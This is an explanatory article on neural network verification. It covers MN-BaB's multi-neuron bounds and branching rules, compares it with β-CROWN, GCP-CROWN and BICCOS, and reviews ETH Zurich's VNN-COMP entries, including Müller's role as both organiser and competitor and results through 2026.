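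Any permitted values of α, β and γ give a valid bound. Every value the network can take satisfies the constraints, so the expression in brackets after γ is zero or negative, and adding a non-negative multiple of it never raises the right-hand side. MN-BaB improves the multipliers by gradient ascent and can therefore stop at any time, even before it finds the best ones, whereas an LP solver would work towards the exact optimum.

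In the two-input example, f = 2.5 − y, and its true minimum is 0.5. With the constraint from kPoly, the bound changes with γ as follows:

| γ | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, with lower line 0 | −1.5 |

All four bounds are valid, but only γ = 0.5 proves the property.

MN-BaB also uses this calculation to look for a counterexample, by running the network on the input that minimizes the final linear function. If f is negative there, the property is false and the search ends. If the search continues until every ReLU is split, the network is linear in each subproblem and the best β gives the exact minimum. Ferrari and colleagues use this to show that MN-BaB is complete.

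### Choosing which neuron to split

The choice of which neuron to split strongly affects the number of subproblems and remains an active research topic. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) says that scalability depends critically on this choice. Earlier rules such as BaBSR estimate how much each split would improve a bound computed from single-neuron relaxations. Ferrari and colleagues argued that these estimates may lead to poor choices when the verifier also uses multi-neuron constraints.

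Their first rule, Active Constraint Score (ACS), uses the multipliers that MN-BaB has already computed. A large γ means that the constraint is holding the bound in place. The score of neuron j is

s_j = |γP|_j + |γP̂|_j

which measures how strongly the active constraints depend on the neuron's output and input. MN-BaB splits the neuron with the highest score.

The second rule, Cost Adjusted Branching (CAB), divides any such score by the estimated number of arithmetic operations needed to bound the new subproblems. A split leaves the limits in earlier layers unchanged, so MN-BaB recomputes only those in later layers. Splits near the end of the network therefore take less computation, and CAB favours them when the scores are similar.

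### Experiments

Ferrari and colleagues compared MN-BaB with ERAN, OVAL and β-CROWN on eight networks. They used the first 1,000 test images, or the first 100 for the three residual networks (ResNets), which have connections that skip layers. The table gives the percentage of images proved robust and the average time. MN-BaB ran with ACS and CAB switched on. The limit again comes from attacks.

| Network | ε | ERAN | OVAL | β-CROWN | MN-BaB | Limit |
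|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvSmall | 0.12 | 73.2 (38 s) | 69.8 (26 s) | 71.6 (46 s) | 70.3 (26 s) | 73.2 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 0.30 | 78.6 (6 s) | – | 77.7 (78 s) | 77.2 (46 s) | 78.6 |
| MNIST ConvSuper | 0.18 | 0.5 (142 s) | – | – | 17.6 (91 s) | 37.3 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 2/255 | 47.2 (54 s) | 46.2 (18 s) | 46.3 (18 s) | 45.8 (18 s) | 48.1 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 2/255 | 48.2 (128 s) | 50.6 (42 s) | 50.3 (55 s) | 51.5 (37 s) | 55.0 |
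| ResNet6-A | 1/255 | 45 (115 s) | – | 52 (263 s) | 55 (171 s) | 75 |
| ResNet6-B | 1/255 | 66 (49 s) | – | 67 (106 s) | 67 (38 s) | 71 |
| ResNet8-A | 1/255 | 11 (363 s) | – | 18 (497 s) | 23 (371 s) | 70 |

ERAN was still the best tool on the three easiest networks, where its MILP encoding could settle almost every image. MN-BaB did better where MILP no longer scaled. On all three MNIST networks and on CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, however, MN-BaB verified slightly more images with the older BaBSR branching rule than with ACS.

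The paper's reported gain of "up to 28%" corresponds to ResNet8-A, a CIFAR-10 network with 11,364 ReLUs and 83% standard accuracy. MN-BaB proved 23 images robust and β-CROWN proved 18, a difference of five images. Another 47 images remained undecided.

Ferrari and colleagues then switched off parts of MN-BaB to see what each contributed. ResNet6-A and ResNet6-B have the same architecture, but stronger adversarial training made ResNet6-B easier to verify.

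| Splitting rule | Multi-neuron constraints | ResNet6-A | ResNet6-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 30 (0.4 s) | 58 (0.7 s) |
| None | Yes | 39 (13 s) | 61 (4 s) |
| BaBSR | No | 42 (247 s) | 61 (78 s) |
| BaBSR | Yes | 47 (213 s) | 63 (66 s) |
| ACS | Yes | 51 (186 s) | 65 (52 s) |
| ACS with CAB | Yes | 55 (171 s) | 67 (38 s) |

With BaBSR, the constraints raised the total on ResNet6-A from 42 to 47. The new splitting rules then raised it to 55, a larger gain. The two effects are hard to separate completely because ACS needs the constraints' multipliers.

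The constraints and ACS reduced the search much more than these totals show. On problems that needed splitting, the constraints cut the number of subproblems by two to three orders of magnitude, and ACS cut it by another one to two. Average times fell far less, partly because each bound took longer to compute and partly because unsolved images still ran until the 600-second limit. On some hard properties, MN-BaB took up to 33 times as long without the constraints and ACS.

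### The cost of the constraints

MN-BaB moved the bounding to the GPU, but it still computes the PRIMA constraints on the CPU. Using these constraints raised the average time on ResNet6-A from 0.4 to 13 seconds, even before any splitting. Memory also limits how many subproblems MN-BaB can process at once. It processed between 100 and 400 on MNIST ConvSmall, which has 3,604 ReLUs, but only between one and eight on ConvSuper, which has 88,500.

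*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes computing multi-neuron constraints only for selected neurons, because computing them for all neurons adds significant run time.

### Cutting planes

*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced GCP-CROWN a few months after MN-BaB. A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that tightens a relaxation without removing any real solution. Zhang and colleagues regard MN-BaB's constraints as a restricted kind of cut, because each one links a few neurons in a single layer. GCP-CROWN accepts cuts that involve any combination of layers, as well as the variables that record whether each ReLU is active. It enforces these cuts through non-negative multipliers. A MILP solver on the CPU looks for cuts while branch and bound runs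 on the GPU, so the search does not have to wait for the solver.

This works well on small networks, but on large ones the solver may not find any cuts before time runs out. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, dropped the solver and derived cuts from the search itself. Their method is called BICCOS. Suppose it has proved the subproblem in which neurons A and B are both inactive. No counterexample can then have both inactive, and BICCOS can record this as

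z_A + z_B ≥ 1

where z is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. The other branches of the same search tree already satisfy this inequality, so it doesn't help them as it stands. BICCOS therefore checks whether fewer splits would have been enough for the proof. If B alone was enough, the cut becomes z_B ≥ 1, which can help elsewhere in the tree. BICCOS also builds several short search trees at the start and shares cuts between them.

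Zhou and colleagues list the following percentages of images proved robust on four CIFAR-10 networks:

| Network | ERAN | MN-BaB | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv | 41.5 | 42.5 | 45.5 | 48.5 | 49.0 | 50.0 |
| CNN-A-Adv-4 | 45.0 | 46.0 | 46.5 | 48.0 | 48.5 | 49.5 |
| CNN-A-Mix | 37.5 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 53.0 |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 48.5 | 49.0 | 51.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.5 |

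MN-BaB finished behind β-CROWN on all four networks, even though β-CROWN uses no multi-neuron constraints and had a limit of 200 seconds per image, compared with 600 for MN-BaB. On CNN-A-Mix, MN-BaB also finished behind ERAN. These results contrast with those Ferrari and colleagues reported on the ResNets. However, the MN-BaB figures come from Zhang and colleagues, who develop a competing tool, and MN-BaB's developers might have chosen better settings.

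MN-BaB can be compared with other verifiers on two problem sets from the 2022 competition, where its own team configured it, though the hardware differed. On oval21, which has 30 problems on small CIFAR-10 networks, MN-BaB proved 19, β-CROWN 20, GCP-CROWN 25 and BICCOS 26, so the more general cuts clearly helped. On larger networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two image collections with more classes, MN-BaB proved 60 properties and BICCOS 72. But β-CROWN proved 70 without any cuts, which suggests that most of the gap between MN-BaB and BICCOS there had another cause.

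## How did the ETH tools fare in VNN-COMP, and what was Müller's part in running it?

ETH Zurich entered the competition three times: with ERAN in 2020 and 2021, and with MN-BaB in 2022. Neither tool has competed since.

### ERAN in 2020 and 2021

ERAN was one of eight entrants in 2020, the edition without a winner. According to Brix and colleagues, the teams ran their tools on their own computers, which had from 16 to 756 gigabytes of memory, so the results cannot be compared fairly.

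In 2021, twelve teams competed on eight scored benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won and VeriNet, from Imperial College London, came second. ERAN and OVAL shared third place because their order depended on how the organisers corrected for start-up time. ERAN took 7.1 seconds to start with the GPU and 3.7 seconds without it. The first correction method used a single start-up time for each tool, so it counted about 3.4 seconds of start-up time against each of ERAN's GPU runs, and ERAN lost speed bonuses as a result.

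| Start-up correction | α,β-CROWN | VeriNet | ERAN | OVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One figure per tool | 779.2 | 701.2 | 581.1 | 582.0 |
| One figure per mode | 779.7 | 705.0 | 643.4 | 581.8 |

Under the first method, the gap was so small that the rule for judging disputed answers could also change the order. The second method is fairer because the extra seconds had nothing to do with verification, and under it ERAN is clearly third. The difference between the methods is large because speed bonuses were worth many points. On VeriVital, a benchmark of small MNIST networks with pooling layers, ERAN earned 580 points for solving 58 instances and another 113 in speed bonuses.

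ERAN also gained from supporting more types of network. It scored 80.6 on the benchmark of residual networks, which OVAL did not enter. On the seven scored benchmarks that both tools entered, OVAL scored higher in total, 581.8 to 562.8.

The next table uses the second correction. Each pair of numbers gives the properties a tool proved and the violations it found.

| 2021 benchmark | ERAN | Top-scoring tool | ERAN's score |
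|---|---|---|---|
| VeriVital | 51 / 7 | α,β-CROWN, 53 / 7 | 98.4 |
| Marabou CIFAR-10 | 0 / 52 | α,β-CROWN, 1 / 52 | 98.1 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 34 / 22 | α,β-CROWN, 49 / 21 | 84.7 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNets | 43 / 0 | α,β-CROWN, 58 / 0 | 80.6 |
| NN4Sys (database indexing) | 67 / 4 | α,β-CROWN, 70 / 5 | 80.2 |
| ACAS Xu | 125 / 46 | nnenum, 138 / 47 | 78.8 |
| ERAN's own benchmark | 46 / 1 | α,β-CROWN, 60 / 1 | 70.1 |
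| oval21 | 6 / 2 | OVAL, 12 / 2 | 52.4 |

ERAN tied with α,β-CROWN for the most violations found, with 177 including those on an unscored benchmark. It was weaker at proving properties, especially on the oval21 benchmark. The OVAL team had set the permitted change separately for each image to make the benchmark hard for both simple relaxations and standard attacks. OVAL and α,β-CROWN, which use branch and bound, each proved twice as many of these properties as ERAN.

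More surprisingly, ERAN came third on the benchmark its own team had proposed, behind α,β-CROWN and VeriNet, and earned no speed bonuses. The benchmark was meant to compare a ReLU network with a sigmoid network, using 36 MNIST images for each, and ERAN had supported sigmoid for years.

The hardware partly explains why ERAN did not do better. ERAN computed its relaxations on the GPU but ran its LP and MILP solver on the CPU, and the competition's GPU machine had only 8 virtual processors, against 48 on the CPU machine. In its description for Bak and colleagues, the ERAN team wrote that the weak CPU had limited the tool's performance. ERAN did not use the GPU on ACAS Xu or on its own benchmark, so the shortage of processors probably hurt most there. But α,β-CROWN won on the same type of machine, and it also used a MILP solver on some benchmarks.

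In incomplete mode, ERAN also used the same strategy for every instance in a benchmark, trying an attack first and then a fixed series of increasingly precise relaxations. It could therefore run out of time on an instance that it would have proved by trying a more precise relaxation earlier.

### MN-BaB in 2022

MN-BaB came second of eleven tools in 2022, with 1,017.5 points out of a possible 1,300. α,β-CROWN won again with 1,274.9, and VeriNet came third with 892.4. All three used a GPU, combined bound propagation with branch and bound, and entered every benchmark. The fourth tool, nnenum, scored 534.0. Müller and colleagues record no wrong answers from MN-BaB.

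The table lists the benchmarks in order of MN-BaB's score, along with who proposed them.

| 2022 benchmark | Proposed by | α,β-CROWN | MN-BaB | VeriNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRI ResNet B | MN-BaB team | 100 | 100 | 73.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | Veena Krish, Stony Brook | 100 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| Collins RUL (aircraft maintenance) | Collins Aerospace | 84.2 | 98.3 | 81.2 |
| SRI ResNet A | MN-BaB team | 100 | 96.3 | 69.7 |
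| Two-level lattice networks | James Ferlez (FastBATLLNN) | 91.9 | 94.8 | 83.3 |
| Probability density | Stanley Bak (nnenum) | 98.8 | 89.5 | 93.2 |
| MNIST, fully connected | VeriNet team | 100 | 83.5 | 84.8 |
| CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet ResNets | α,β-CROWN team | 100 | 82.9 | 66.4 |
| oval21 | OVAL team | 100 | 70.4 | 64.9 |
| NN4Sys | α,β-CROWN team | 100 | 63.4 | 36.7 |
| CIFAR bias field | VeriNet team | 100 | 54.9 | 98.0 |
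| Carvana (image segmentation) | Changan Automobile | 100 | 44.7 | 6.4 |
| VGGNet16 | Stanley Bak (nnenum) | 100 | 39.2 | 34.1 |

About three quarters of MN-BaB's deficit to α,β-CROWN came from the last four benchmarks:

- **VGGNet16** is an image classifier with 13.6 million neurons. MN-BaB proved 5 properties and α,β-CROWN 14. Even nnenum, running on a CPU, proved 11. MN-BaB's GPU had 16 gigabytes of memory, which may have been too little for a network this large.
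- **Carvana** uses networks that separate cars from the background. The property is that at least about 90% of the pixels stay correctly labelled when the image changes slightly. MN-BaB proved 19 instances and α,β-CROWN 39. α,β-CROWN was the faster tool on every instance that both solved.
- **CIFAR bias field** describes smooth changes in brightness across an image with just 16 numbers. MN-BaB proved 36 instances, while α,β-CROWN and VeriNet each proved 69.
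- **NN4Sys** had grown since 2021 to include networks that estimate how many database records match a query. MN-BaB proved 106 instances and α,β-CROWN 152.

The gap was small on the other benchmarks. On the reinforcement learning benchmark, all three leading tools solved the same 296 instances and differed only in speed. On the lattice networks, MN-BaB and α,β-CROWN each solved 32 instances, but MN-BaB was faster more often. MN-BaB's lead on the Collins benchmark is less meaningful, because α,β-CROWN lost 100 points there over its missing counterexample file.

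MN-BaB clearly improved on ERAN in some areas. On oval21, ERAN had proved half as many properties as the best tool, while MN-BaB proved about three quarters as many. But MN-BaB did worse than ERAN on ACAS Xu, which was unscored in 2022. With the same 186 instances and time limit in both years, ERAN proved 125 properties and MN-BaB proved 110. nnenum proved 139.

The leading tools also had different strengths. nnenum, fourth overall, had the best score on the Collins and probability density benchmarks. On the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, MN-BaB and VeriNet each found three violations, while α,β-CROWN found none. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed that benchmark and had already removed the images on which its own attack succeeded. Running two of these verifiers would therefore have settled more instances than running only the winner.

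### Müller as competitor and organiser

Mark Niklas Müller was on the ERAN team in 2021. In 2022 he was on the MN-BaB team, helped organise the competition, and shared first authorship of its results report with Christopher Brix of RWTH Aachen University. His lab, the SRI Lab, paid for teams to test their tools before the deadline on the same types of Amazon machine as in the final run.

This is an obvious conflict of interest. An organiser can influence the rules, help to settle disputes and see problems with other teams' submissions. But Müller's position was normal for VNN-COMP, as the field is small and the people willing to run a competition are often those who build the tools. Stanley Bak, Taylor Johnson and Changliu Liu wrote the 2021 report, and all three had entered tools (nnenum, NNV and NV.jl respectively). In 2022 Bak entered nnenum again and Brix entered Debona. Bak also proposed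 two of that year's benchmarks, and nnenum came first on one and second on the other.

Several safeguards limited an organiser's ability to favour a tool in 2022. Teams submitted their tools through a website that installed and ran them automatically, whereas in 2021 the organisers had done this by hand and often had to debug the software with the teams. Instances were random, counterexamples were compulsory, and teams had to finalise their settings before seeing the final instances. The organisers published the results of every run and the scoring scripts, so a rival could recalculate the ranking.

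The money for test runs was available to every team, so it did not directly favour MN-BaB and, if anything, helped competitors with smaller budgets.

These measures were less effective against subtler advantages. The random instances changed the images but often kept the same networks, and Brix and colleagues acknowledge that teams tuned their tools to individual networks. A team that proposed a benchmark had usually worked with its networks longer than the other teams had.

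The SRI ResNet benchmarks, proposed by the MN-BaB team, are the clearest case. Their two CIFAR-10 networks, A and B, closely resemble ResNet6-A and ResNet6-B from the MN-BaB paper, where the tool had matched or beaten β-CROWN. The team said it wanted to see how training affects verifiers, which earlier editions had not tested directly. The specifications used random images and allowed changes of at most 0.7 times the smallest change for which an attack had succeeded.

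MN-BaB did well on both benchmarks but did not beat α,β-CROWN on either. On network A, it proved 18 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 20. On network B, it proved 27 to α,β-CROWN's 28, but the two tools tied on points because of speed bonuses.

MN-BaB would still have finished second without its own two benchmarks. Subtracting them from the published totals leaves MN-BaB with 821.2 points and VeriNet with 748.9. This reduces MN-BaB's lead from 125.1 to 72.3, so the two benchmarks accounted for about 40% of it. The top three also keep the same order on the seven benchmarks that none of them proposed, where α,β-CROWN has 674.9 points, MN-BaB 536.5 and VeriNet 463.0.

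This calculation cannot rule out every advantage, since an organiser might also shape the rules, but the two rules most relevant to MN-BaB do not suggest that Müller did so. One subtracted start-up time, which helped MN-BaB because it took 8.2 seconds to start, longer than any other tool, but that rule dates from 2021. The other required tools to save counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN lost its 100 points under it. Bak and colleagues had proposed this requirement a year earlier, and α,β-CROWN won by such a wide margin that the penalty did not affect the placings.

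Müller also co-authored the review of VNN-COMP's first three years, which credits ERAN's 2021 entry with introducing multi-neuron constraints to the competition. The credit seems fair, because ERAN's 2021 description cites PRIMA and no other entrant's description that year mentions such constraints.

The annual reports from 2023 to 2026 do not list Müller as an author. Organisers and competitors continued to overlap without him. In 2023, Brix was first author of the report and a member of the winning α,β-CROWN team.

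### The competition after 2022

No ETH tool appears in the participant lists from 2023 through 2026. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists eight tools, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven.

| Year | ETH entry | First | Second | Third |
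|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | ERAN | α,β-CROWN | VeriNet | ERAN and OVAL |
| 2022 | MN-BaB | α,β-CROWN | MN-BaB | VeriNet |
| 2023 | None | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | PyRAT |
| 2024 | None | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | Marabou |
| 2025 | None | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
| 2026 | None | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |

The lists include no reason for ETH's absence. The work involved may have played a part, but this is a guess. In 2022, 18 teams registered but only 11 submitted a tool, and Brix and colleagues suspected that many could not spare the effort to support so many benchmarks. The number of scored benchmarks grew from 13 in 2022 to 30 across two tracks in 2026. VeriNet, the other strong tool of 2021 and 2022, disappeared from the lists at the same time as ETH's tools.

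In 2026, α,β-CROWN scored 2,344.0 out of a possible 2,400 on the main track, ahead of Vibecheck with 2,278.6, PyRAT with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT with 1,725.5. PyRAT comes from the French research institute CEA-List. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck, a new verifier, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. It combines known techniques, including zonotopes, MILP and bound propagation with adjustable slopes, with a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that its developers think may be new. Ladner and colleagues, who include Bak, list no wrong answers from it.

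DeepPoly's influence is easiest to see in tools from other groups. By 2021, Marabou was using DeepPoly's analysis to tighten bounds before its exact search. According to the 2023 report by Brix and colleagues, Marabou still used this type of analysis on vision transformers, and nnenum had just added bounds similar to those of DeepPoly and CROWN. The 2024 and 2025 descriptions of nnenum repeat this.

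By 2026 most entrants that used such bounds cited CROWN instead. α,β-CROWN builds on it directly, Bright, from the University of Kent, implements several of its extensions, and Vibecheck adjusts its slopes as α-CROWN does. Since CROWN and DeepPoly give equivalent bounds and CROWN appeared first, these tools are evidence that the technique lasted, but not that their developers took it from ETH. None of the 2026 tool descriptions mentions multi-neuron constraints, although α,β-CROWN uses the more general cutting planes.

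SuperSimple, a 2026 entry, gives an idea of how far such bounds go without branch and bound. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University deliberately kept the tool basic. It tries an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if all three fail. It came ninth of 13. On the main track it found 1,007 violations, not far short of α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but it proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN.
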